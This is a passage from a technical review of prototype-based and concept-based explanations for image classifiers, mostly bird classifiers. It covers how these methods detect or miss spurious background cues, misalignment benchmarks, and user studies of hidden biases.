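where *w*\* holds the best weights and *H* describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. All the weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. Removing prototype *j* means finding the points in the ellipsoid with *w*ⱼ = 0, which takes seconds. If there are none, the program reports that the prototype can't be removed without exceeding the limit.

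Suppose two prototypes both show sky and have weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest loss is 0.50 and the limit is 0.55. Let *H* have 1s on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, because the two prototypes nearly always respond together. Setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by only 0.015, because the second weight can rise from 0.6 to 0.96 to compensate. If the prototypes responded independently, with zeros in place of the 0.9s, the same removal would raise the loss by 0.08 to 0.58, which exceeds the limit.

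The guarantee therefore means only that the rejected prototype no longer counts. The sky may still count nearly as much as before, through a near-duplicate prototype that the user overlooked. Donnelly and colleagues show a similar shift in a real network, where removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, although the two prototypes in their example looked quite different.

The limit also depends on the training data, where a spurious cue is helpful by definition. Proto-RSet is therefore most likely to reject the removal of a background prototype when the network relies on it heavily. In a test on skin lesions, it rejected the removal of a prototype that seemed confounded. When Donnelly and colleagues forced the removal, test accuracy fell from 70.4% to 57.9%, which they take as confirmation that the rejection was right. But accuracy would also fall if the network relied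 on a spurious correlation present in both the training and test photographs.

### Users who knew what to look for

Donnelly and colleagues also ran a user study. They added a coloured square to every training photograph of the first 100 CUB species, using a different colour for each species, and left the other 100 unchanged. They trained several ProtoPNets and picked the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, since that suggested it relied heavily on the squares. It had 1,509 prototypes, including 27 that the researchers identified as clearly showing only a square.

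Participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, had to remove the prototypes that focused entirely on a colour patch. Of the 51 who finished, Donnelly and colleagues rejected 20, either for finding no more than two of the 27 or for removing more than two prototypes from photographs without a square. The 31 who remained removed 80.8 prototypes on average and took 33.6 minutes to produce a corrected network. The researchers then applied each person's choices with four methods:

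| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Setting the weights to zero | 0.0 minutes | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Penalising the weights and retraining the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times faster than ProtoPDebug and far more predictable, but it didn't make the network more accurate, even though the validation photographs contained no squares. This may be because prototypes of squares activate only weakly when there is no square to match. The harm would then come from the bird features that the network never learned, which reweighting the existing prototypes can't supply.

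Donnelly and colleagues inspected the corrected networks for one randomly chosen participant who had found all 27 clear cases. ProtoPDebug's network still had 21 prototypes that mostly showed squares (6.3% of the total), and Proto-RSet's had 7 (0.5%). The participant had not marked those seven, so they missed some less obvious cases despite being told to look for a bright artificial square.

The study supports the modest claim that many people can pick out prototypes of a cue they have been told about. Even this may be optimistic, because the accuracy figures exclude the two in five participants who failed the check. The later version of the ProtoPDebug paper reports an online experiment in which laypeople's feedback also helped produce prototypes free of confounders. Neither result shows that people would object, without being prompted, to a prototype showing a patch of sea beside a gull.

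### Prototypes shared between species

PIP-Net, a more recent design, shares its prototypes between classes. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, describe how it works. At each grid position, the network divides a total activation of 1 among all the prototypes, which encourages each patch to belong to just one of them. It takes the highest activation of each prototype across the picture, *a*ⱼ, and computes

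score for class *k* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ · *w*ⱼₖ, with every *w*ⱼₖ ≥ 0

Most of the weights between prototypes and classes are zero, and no prototype can directly lower a class's score. If a water prototype's activation reaches 0.95 and its weight for "gull" is 2, it adds 1.9 to the gull's score. The explanation shows the ten training patches that activate the prototype most. Because all ten contain water, readers can see what the prototype detects more easily than they could from a single patch.

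ProtoPNet's separation loss discourages a sea prototype for gulls if terns also appear over the sea. PIP-Net shares prototypes between classes and can use one water prototype for both, so broad habitat cues may be more likely to appear in its explanations. Correcting one shared prototype could then cover many species.

PIP-Net learns its prototypes partly in a pretraining stage that doesn't use the labels, so a water prototype may exist simply because water is common in the photographs. Such a prototype shows that the network encodes water, but it can affect the prediction only if it has a positive weight for some class. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* describes how this pretraining helps reveal unwanted text in X-rays, and how people can correct the network by switching off the prototypes responsible.

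A prototype that mixes two things is harder to correct. Michalski and colleagues found prototypes that combined, for example, throats and heads of different colours. They copy such a prototype, have a user or a program sort its patches into two groups, and train each copy on one group. They designed this method to make explanations clearer, but it might also help if a prototype combined webbed feet with the water around them, because switching off the whole prototype would also remove the feet.

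Purity, the usual quality score for PIP-Net's prototypes, wouldn't reveal a background prototype. It is the share of a prototype's top patches that show its most common bird part. CUB's part annotations mark only the bird, so a prototype that consistently showed water would have no part to match. On CUB, PIP-Net's purity is 0.92 with a ConvNeXt-Tiny base network and 0.63 with a ResNet-50.

Switching off a water prototype has the same weakness as deleting a scene concept from a bottleneck, because other prototypes may carry the same information. Enouen and Galhotra therefore also applied CBDebug to PIP-Net, using the activations of the rejected prototypes in place of concept scores. They report better results than earlier retraining methods for prototype networks. Unlike ProtoPDebug, their procedure treats a rejected prototype as irrelevant to every class, so a user can't forbid water for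 gulls and keep it for another species.

### Prototypes with concept names

PIP-Net's explanations leave the reader to work out what a group of patches has in common. A concept bottleneck provides a name, such as "hooked seabird bill", but doesn't show what in the image the network matches to that name. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) combine prototypes with named concepts.

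The model first uses a segmentation network to cut the picture into parts. It compares each part with a set of prototypes, each with an image and a list of concepts. A part takes on the concepts of the prototypes it resembles, and a final layer predicts the label from yes-or-no concept values. A user can look up every prototype that counts as evidence for a concept. If one prototype for "hooked seabird bill" showed waves, the user could see the mismatch and delete the prototype or correct its concepts.

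Two features of the design make such a check more trustworthy. The model blanks out everything outside a part before computing its features, like the early masking that Aniraj and colleagues found much more effective than late masking. It also converts each prototype to an image and back before using it, so the prototype can't contain information missing from the picture the user sees.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested the model on celebrity faces, coloured digits and computer-generated objects, but not on birds. To test corrections, they mislabelled 30% of the 3s and 4s in the training digits, which produced prototypes with the wrong concepts. Deleting those prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled digits from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A mislabelled digit is easy to spot, though, and digits are not naturally linked to their surroundings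 the way gulls are to the sea.

On bird photographs, much would depend on the segmentation. If it extracted only the bird, the background could hardly influence the prediction. If it also extracted pieces of the scene, a sea prototype could appear in the table, but CUB's attributes name only bird features, so anyone who inspected that row would easily notice the wrong label. A loose outline would make the error harder to notice, because a prototype of a gull's bill with a strip of sea around it would look like a good example of a bill.

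## Whether a prototype's highlighted region shows where its evidence comes from

A prototype explanation can mislead even when the highlighted patch contains only feathers. ProtoPNet draws a box on a wing because the feature at that grid position resembles a stored wing feature. But the network computed that feature from a much larger part of the photograph, so the resemblance may partly depend on background such as water.

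### How the box gets onto the wing

ProtoPNet compares a prototype with each cell in a 7 × 7 grid of image features, which gives a 7 × 7 map of similarities. The program enlarges this map to the size of the photograph, keeps the 10% of pixels with the highest values, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, those pixels would fill a square about 71 pixels wide. If the highest values lie in two separate places, the rectangle also covers the area between them.

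None of these steps traces the similarity back to the pixels that produced it. A late feature's receptive field, the area of the photograph that can affect it, may cover much of the photograph, which is also why late masking fails. The enlargement still treats a feature in the top left of the grid as describing the top left of the photograph.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this mismatch spatial misalignment. For a prototype *p* and a picture *x* with features *f*(*x*), they define it as

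Δ = max over *x′* of ‖sim(*p*, *f*(*x*)) − sim(*p*, *f*(*x′*))‖

where *x′* may differ from *x* only outside the highlighted region. It is the prototype counterpart of the locality measure for concept scores. If Δ is zero, nothing outside the region affects the match.

Nobody can try every possible *x′*, so Sacha and colleagues search for a damaging one. For each CUB test photograph, they take the prototype with the strongest match and leave the pixels inside its box alone. They then adjust the pixels outside in 40 small steps, each time in the direction that weakens the match. Four measures compare the original picture with the altered one:

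| Measure | What it compares | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Location change (PLC) | 1 minus the area shared by the old and new boxes, divided by the total area they cover | An 80-pixel square box moves 20 pixels sideways: 1 − 4,800/8,000 = 40% |
| Activation change (PAC) | Relative drop in the prototype's best match | From 4.0 to 3.0: 25% |
| Rank change (PRC) | Increase in the number of other species' prototypes that match more strongly | From 0 to 12: 12 |
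| Accuracy change (AC) | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points | From 80% to 74%: 6 |

They tested ProtoPNet and three related networks. TesNet measures similarity by projecting features onto the prototypes rather than by measuring distance, ProtoPool shares prototypes between species, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. All four used a ResNet-34, and the figures are averages over three training runs. The "adjusted" rows give results for the training variant that Sacha and colleagues judged best for each network.

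| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, adjusted | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| TesNet, adjusted | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, adjusted | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2%, 77.4% |
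| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, adjusted | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9%, 78.0% |

(For the adjusted TesNet, the paper prints an accuracy change of 1.9 points, although the two accuracies differ by 1.1.)

ProtoPNet's strongest prototype lost almost a quarter of its activation on average, even though no pixel in its box had changed. With a VGG16, whose features have smaller receptive fields, the loss was 7.0% and the rank change fell from 13.5 to 1.2. This supports the receptive-field explanation, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

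Activation change also depends on the similarity formula, which makes comparisons between designs less reliable. ProtoPNet uses a logarithm, so the same increase in squared distance lowers the similarity by a larger percentage when the match is close. With *ε* = 0.01, moving a feature from a squared distance of 0.02 to 0.05 lowers the similarity from 3.53 to 2.86, or 19%, while moving it from 0.90 to 0.93 lowers it by only 2%. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet is robust because of its different similarity function, since removing its special training terms made little difference.

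The remedy in the adjusted networks is an alignment loss, masking augmentation, or both. The alignment loss penalises any difference between the similarity map for each training picture and the map the network produces when everything outside the highlighted region is blanked out. Masking augmentation covers up to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training pictures.

For ProtoPNet, a strong alignment loss alone reduced the activation change to 2.9%, but accuracy still fell by 6.8 points when the pixels outside the box changed. Masking alone left a larger activation change (5.0%), but accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, and ordinary accuracy rose to 78.6%. Comparing the networks only by the activation of the top prototype would therefore favor the one trained with the alignment loss, even though its predictions were easier to disturb.

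These figures don't measure background reliance. If the box is on a wing, the area outside it includes the bird's head, and other prototypes may properly respond to changes there. Accuracy could therefore drop somewhat even if the boxes were perfectly aligned.

The changes are also adversarial, meaning that the experimenters chose them to do as much damage as possible. They show that a wing prototype can depend on pixels outside its box, but not how much it depends on natural scenery. A low score doesn't prove that the prototype ignores the background either, because small changes to a lake don't test what happens when a forest replaces it. As with concept scores, swapping the background would test this more directly.

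### Matches that look right for the wrong reason

Even a perfectly placed box may not show what the network responded to. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, used ProtoPNets trained on CUB to show that patches with similar features can look different, and that patches that look alike can have different features.

Hoffmann and colleagues took correctly classified photographs and changed pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people can't see. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. They tried to move each of the top five prototypes to an arbitrary place in 200 photographs. At least one moved in 99.5% of the photographs for a ResNet-18 and 93.0% for a ResNet-34. Training on perturbed pictures lowered these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by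 about 20 percentage points.

In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues planted a cue by saving the training pictures of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint compression marks. They did not compress the pictures of the other 100 species.

| Base network | Test pictures compressed as in training | Original test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
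| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

If the ResNet-18 kept an accuracy of about 80% on the uncompressed species, they alone would account for 40 points of its 44.8% overall accuracy. It would then have recognised only about one in ten birds of the other species once the compression marks were gone. Yet in the examples Hoffmann and colleagues show, the explanations for compressed pictures look sensible and match parts of the test bird to similar parts of training birds.

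No box could have exposed this cue, because the marks cover the bird as well as its surroundings. Some natural cues could be hidden in the same way. If gulls in the training photographs often have bluish light from the sea on their feathers, a wing prototype could respond to that light while its box shows only a wing.

### Synthetic birds with removable parts

It's hard to remove a bird's beak from a real photograph without leaving a hole. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by rendering artificial birds from five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of parts, and random objects appear in the background. The program can render any scene again without a chosen part or object. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so pictures with a part removed resemble ones the network was trained on.

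Hesse and colleagues measure background independence as the share of background objects whose removal lowers the correct species' score by less than 5%. ProtoPNet scored 1.00. But of the 1,000 patches they examined from its explanations, 26.3% didn't touch any of the five bird parts. Some of these patches may show the bird's body, which isn't one of the five, but others show only background.

The feature at a highlighted background position may contain information about the bird next to it, just as a feature on the wing may contain information about the water. A sky prototype is therefore not proof that the classifier relies on the background, but it is a good reason to try a background swap.

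However, ProtoPNet's perfect score is weak evidence of how it behaves on CUB. Hesse and colleagues placed the background objects at random and confirmed that a network can't identify a species once all five of the bird's parts are removed, so the background couldn't help ProtoPNet classify the birds. They also removed background objects one at a time and never removed the whole background.

FunnyBirds can also show whether the parts that an explanation ranks highest are the ones that matter most. Hesse and colleagues remove each part in turn, record how far the species score drops, and compute

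single deletion = ½ + ½ × average rank correlation between claimed and actual importance

ProtoPNet originally scored 0.24 in the FunnyBirds evaluation, a correlation of −0.52, so the parts it ranked highest tended to matter least. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) traced this result to a programming error. After the correction, ProtoPNet scored 0.75, a correlation of +0.50.

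Using the similarity maps instead of boxes raised the score further, to 0.83. In one example, a box covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, while the similarity map gave them zero. Maps are evidently the better way to show a match, but they still show only where the similarity is high, not which pixels caused it.

### A fixed vocabulary of prototypes

In a more recent design, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, leave the pretrained network unchanged and learn a codebook, a fixed list of typical features. The method repeatedly assigns each grid position's feature *z* to the most similar code and moves that code towards it, minimising the average of

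‖*z* − *c*‖²

where *c* is the nearest code. After this training, the codes act as prototypes. The final layer works much like PIP-Net's.

Janusz and colleagues ran the misalignment test of Sacha and colleagues on InfoDisent, ProtoViT and two versions of ProtoQuant. One ProtoQuant version uses ConvNeXt, and the other three networks use vision transformers.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
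|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.7% | 6.8% | 0.34 | 87.9%, 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 20.3% | 0.07% | 0.23 | 85.2%, 84.9% |
| ProtoViT | 21.7% | 2.9% | 1.28 | 85.4%, 82.8% |
| InfoDisent | 0.4% | 0.1% | 13.66 | 83.7%, 67.2% |

ProtoQuant's predictions are hard to disturb, but the transformer version's boxes still move about as much as ProtoPNet's. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to the method used to draw the boxes. In InfoDisent, by contrast, the top prototype hardly moves or weakens, but accuracy falls by 16 points, so a stable box does not guarantee a stable prediction.

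Janusz and colleagues also report that ProtoQuant beats ProtoPNet on FunnyBirds, with an average score of 0.73 against 0.48. But the 0.48 predates the correction. Recomputing the average from the corrected scores gives about 0.69 for ProtoPNet with boxes and 0.74 with similarity maps, so the advantage mostly disappears.

### Encoding each part alone

A network can rule out this kind of dependence if it never processes the wing together with the water. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (*Keeping Parts Honest*, 2026) build such a classifier, IsoPartFormer, and use the same idea to audit older classifiers. To isolate a region, they run only its patches through a vision transformer, so the patches can't exchange information with the rest of the picture.

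They tested trained classifiers this way, before and after retraining them to work with isolated regions. They also measured how the evidence for each region changes when they paint over parts of the picture. Let *e* be the evidence that an explanation credits to a region in the full picture, *e*(only) the evidence after painting over all the other explained regions, and *e*(without) the evidence after painting over the region itself. Adding up over regions,

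conflation = Σ |*e*(only) − *e*| / Σ |*e*|

retained evidence = Σ |*e*(without)| / Σ |*e*|

Suppose the evidence for a wing is 4.0. Removing the other regions lowers it to 2.5, and removing only the wing lowers it to 3.3. Conflation is then 37.5%, the share of the evidence lost without the other regions, and 82.5% of the evidence remains without the wing.

| Classifier on CUB | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, isolated | Accuracy, isolated and retrained | Conflation | Retained evidence |
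|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |

The most informative column is retained evidence, which shows that a region in these explanations keeps at least two thirds of its evidence after a flat colour replaces its pixels. ProtoViT does as badly as the others on this measure, although its activation changed by only 2.9% in the misalignment test. Small adjustments to the surroundings barely affected its prototypes, even though most of the prototypes' evidence came from those surroundings.

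ProtoViT's low conflation is less reassuring than it looks, because its explained regions cover only 16% of the picture. Painting over the other explained regions therefore leaves most of the picture in place.

Tomczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the drops in accuracy don't show how much of each decision depended on evidence outside the highlighted region, because isolated fragments also differ from the images the models were trained on. Retraining partly addresses this problem, and PDiscoFormer recovers most of its accuracy. The procedure itself doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, since ProtoPNet and ProtoViT were just as accurate when the whole image was treated as a single region.

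IsoPartFormer uses isolation from the start. It separates the bird from the background automatically, crops the picture, and divides the bird into up to six parts. Each part's patches go through the transformer alone. Two parts can exchange information only in a separate calculation for that pair, and the explanation lists the result as the pair's own contribution:

score for a species = Σ contributions of parts + Σ contributions of pairs

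Once the division into parts is fixed, no pixel outside a part can alter that part's contribution, so conflation is exactly zero. Retained evidence falls to 5.9%, and the remaining 5.9% comes from the flat colour. IsoPartFormer reached 91.9% accuracy on CUB, compared with 92.6% for the same design with unrestricted exchange between patches.

Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced one part of a bird with the same part from another species. In the unrestricted version, the new part still favoured the original species in 86% of cases, because the network's representation of it depended on the rest of the bird. In the isolated version, the new part favoured the original species in 3% of cases.

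### Scenery that isolation doesn't keep out

Painting over regions doesn't distinguish the effect of scenery from that of the rest of the bird. In another experiment, Tomczyk and colleagues came closer to a natural background swap by replacing the pixels well outside the bird with those from another CUB photograph, while keeping the original division into parts. This changed the evidence credited to the parts by 14.3% and the prediction for 6.5% of 200 pictures in the unrestricted version, but changed neither in the isolated version.

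When the program located the bird and its parts again in the altered picture, the isolated version's predictions changed for 21.5% of pictures, compared with 18.5% for the unrestricted version. The guarantee applies only to the step after the parts have been chosen. The earlier step that locates the bird uses the whole photograph, so new scenery can shift the crop and the outlines of the parts. The replacement pixels came from other bird photographs and may have included pieces of a second bird, which would make this test harsher than a change of scenery alone.

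A part can also include background. Compared with CUB's outline masks, the automatic mask includes 96% of the bird's pixels, but about 19% of the area it selects is background. Some of its worst failures are on images of hummingbirds at feeders or flowers, where the mask also includes the feeder or flower. If feeders help to identify hummingbirds, IsoPartFormer can use them and attribute the evidence to a part of the bird. A user who sees the part's exact outline could notice the feeder, but would find it harder to notice a thin margin of water around a gull.

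## Whether people find a cue they were not told about

In the user studies described so far, people knew roughly what to look for. Participants in the Proto-RSet study were told to remove prototypes of coloured squares, and the students who reviewed bottleneck concepts for Waterbirds knew that the list might contain spurious ones. A person checking an unfamiliar bird classifier has no such hint. The cue could be water, a feeder or a photographer's watermark, or there may be no cue.

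In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heat maps, TCAV scores and training-point rankings on cues that people had not been told about. A ranking lists the training pictures that most affect the network's error on a given picture. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, so any conclusion about bird classifiers is an inference.

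### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues added one cue at a time to the training pictures of a single class: a small text tag like those on hospital X-rays, a distinctive stripe pattern, or a background blur. In the hand X-rays, for example, only pictures of children before puberty had the tag.

Planting a cue makes it useful but doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. The researchers therefore checked each network by adding the cue to new pictures. If *j* is the class that had the cue in training, the spurious score is

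P(network answers *j* with the cue added | network did not answer *j* without it)

Suppose the tag appeared on beagles in training, and adding it to 200 photographs that the network had labelled as other breeds changes 180 of the labels to "beagle". The score is then 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. As in a background swap, they changed one thing and observed the prediction, so they knew which explanations should show the cue.

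They then compared pairs of explanations using three measures:

| Measure | Explanation tested | Compared with | High similarity means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Spurious network, picture with the cue | An ideal explanation showing only the cue | The method shows the cue |
| Unknown cue | Spurious network, picture without the cue | Normal network, same picture | The method gives no warning |
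| False alarm | Normal network, picture with the cue | Spurious network, same picture | The method suggests reliance where there is none |

### TCAV with and without the right concept

For TCAV, Adebayo and colleagues compared sets of concept scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. When they tested specifically for the tag or the stripe, they found a significant difference, which they interpret as detection. They found no significant difference for the blur, even though they tested specifically for it too.

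To imitate an analyst who doesn't know the cue, they compared only the scores for ordinary concepts. For the hand X-rays, these were six anatomical regions, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores of spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly for any of the three cues. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an analyst with only one network would have even less evidence, with no normal network for comparison. An analyst who tests a bird classifier only for CUB's attributes has a similar problem, because none of those attributes describes scenery.

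The false-alarm result for TCAV is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms, because the normal networks showed no dependence on the cues. But their results table shows no significant difference between normal and spurious networks on this measure, which would be a sign of false alarms under the measure's definition.

The evidence of false alarms is clearer for heat maps. On dog photographs with the tag, the spurious networks' heat maps scored 0.71 to 0.88 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag. Normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81, so a person who saw the tag highlighted would have learned little about whether the network used it. For the blur, even the spurious networks' heat maps scored only 0.29 to 0.35.

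Automatic concept discovery doesn't require an analyst to name the cue, but it can fail to isolate the cue. ACE, one such method, cuts pictures into segments, groups similar ones and treats each group as a concept for TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tested and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. ACE might do better with water and sky, which often fill large, distinct regions. A change in light across the whole scene would be more like the blur, so ACE might miss it.

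### What 200 people recommended

The same researchers asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other. A control condition showed only the classifier's predictions.

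| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, uninformed | Spurious network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The figures are median ratings, and the asterisks mark the conditions that the paper lists as statistically significant.

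Uninformed participants gave the spurious network a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one, so the explanations had some effect. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led these participants to reject the network conclusively. Informed participants rejected it only when shown TCAV explanations, with a median rating of 2.

One-point differences in this table deserve some caution, because informed participants in the control condition rated the spurious network higher than the normal one, and nothing they saw explains why. The training-point ranking lowered uninformed participants' ratings of both networks equally, so it may simply have made people more doubtful. Heat maps and TCAV did better, since uninformed participants gave the normal network 4 and the spurious one 3. The warning also seems to have lowered some ratings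 of the normal network. With TCAV and in the control condition, its median rating was one point lower among informed participants.

A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone found the cue. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, avoided this measure because their pilot participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of the people who gave the spurious dog classifier a 3 may therefore have noticed the tag and not minded it. Others may have given a low rating for reasons unrelated to the tag.

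TCAV's success with informed participants fits an earlier result. The review *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study in which 50 people had to decide whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. Only 52% answered correctly with heat maps, but almost everyone did with TCAV scores. Participants were told the two possible cues in the question, though, so nobody had to think of the caption.

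### A trained classifier in place of the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, but they tested whether explanations contain information about a hidden cue, not whether people can find it. Instead of a human reader, they used a second classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal network.

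The researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes for each of three cues: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. They trained the second classifier on the explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on those from the other 30. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

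The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − *D*(explanations from normal networks, explanations from spurious networks)

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap. The loss is hard to interpret because real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

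They used the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. The ranges below cover the three cues. The ranges for pictures without the cue also cover both the class that had the cue in training and the other classes.

| Explanation | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, without the cue | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 59–90% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
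| Influential training pictures | 80–89% | 71–94% | 68–87% | 62–92% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 53–65% |

For 3dshapes, the second classifier identified the spurious networks almost perfectly from heat maps of pictures that didn't contain the cue, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of it in those heat maps. Concept explanations were the weakest overall, especially when the cue was absent. One reason Cardozo and colleagues give is that a short list of concept values can carry much less information than a heat map.

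These results don't contradict the study with 200 people. An explanation can contain information that people can't see, just as a network can encode the background without using it. The second classifier had also arguably been given the cue, because it was trained on labelled explanations of 140 networks, half of which relied on that cue. Someone auditing a single bird classifier has no such collection, and building one would require choosing a cue to plant.

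Cardozo and colleagues make a good case against the similarity measures in the earlier study. They made perfect heat maps, which highlighted the planted stripe exactly when they should, and useless ones of random noise. On the measure for a known cue, the perfect maps scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97. On the other two measures, both kinds scored about 0.99. The Explainer Divergence Score separated them clearly, with 82% for the perfect maps and 51% for the noise. The weakness of the similarity measures may depend on the pictures and on how the noise is scaled, since Adebayo and colleagues report that unrelated random pictures have a similarity close to zero. It affects only Adebayo and colleagues' heat-map figures, because they compared TCAV scores and people's ratings in other ways.

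### Discovered concepts in the hands of uninformed people

Two studies tested whether people can find a bias with the help of automatically discovered concepts, and the results were very different.

*CRAFT* (2022) presents a method that takes crops of the pictures and arranges the network's activations for them in a table *A*. It then approximates this table as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

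*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ

The columns of *W* are the concepts, and *U* gives how much of each concept a crop contains. The method tests which concepts matter by varying the amounts in *U* and recording how much the network's output changes. The explanation therefore reflects which concepts the prediction uses as well as which ones the network encodes. Users see typical crops for each concept and a map of where it appears in a picture.

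In the test of bias detection, participants studied a classifier's predictions on a dataset of huskies and wolves known for its link between wolves and snow. They had to infer the classifier's rule and then predict its answers for new pictures. Over three sessions, people without explanations were right 56% to 66% of the time, people with ACE's concepts 69% to 73%, and people with the *CRAFT* explanations 91% to 97%. Nobody had to name the cue in advance, so this is the strongest evidence that concept explanations can help people who weren't told about the cue. But *CRAFT* didn't help in a harder task, in which the classifier confused two species of fox. People with its explanations were right about half the time, slightly less often than those without explanations.

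Sixt and colleagues used computer-generated animals built from blocks. The two species differed in leg position, but body colour also gave some information about the label. The background gave none, and changing it altered only 2.6% of the network's answers, in no consistent direction. They recruited 240 people, excluded 48 for poor or confused answers, and asked the rest whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw discovered concepts. A second saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the network's confidence, and a third saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step until the network's answer changed.

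| Explanation | All five attributes | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |

The figures show the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. Of the 59 people who saw concepts, 48 believed that the background mattered when it didn't. Most of them also overlooked the colour that did matter. Of the 71 people who saw the plain grid of pictures, only three made the mistake about the background. Such false alarms matter for bird classifiers, and they are hard to find in a study that includes only networks that rely on a spurious cue.

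Part of the explanation is probably that colour, shape and legs overlap in the picture, so highlighting the animal doesn't show which of them matters. Several participants complained about this. One said that the maps highlighted at least the whole animal in every picture, and that they would have expected only the legs and spine to be highlighted if the position of the legs mattered. In the wolf photographs, the snow lies outside the animal, so a highlighted patch of snow is much easier to interpret. The same is true of water behind a gull. If the water is a narrow strip around the bird, or if the cue is bluish light on its feathers, the task is more like the one with the block animals.

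### Studies with bird photographs

Several user studies of explanations for bird classifiers test something other than whether people can find a hidden cue. The most extensive of these, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), recruited 50 people for each of 19 experiments. In one task, participants saw a CUB photograph, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they chose the correct prediction from four, each with its own explanation. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

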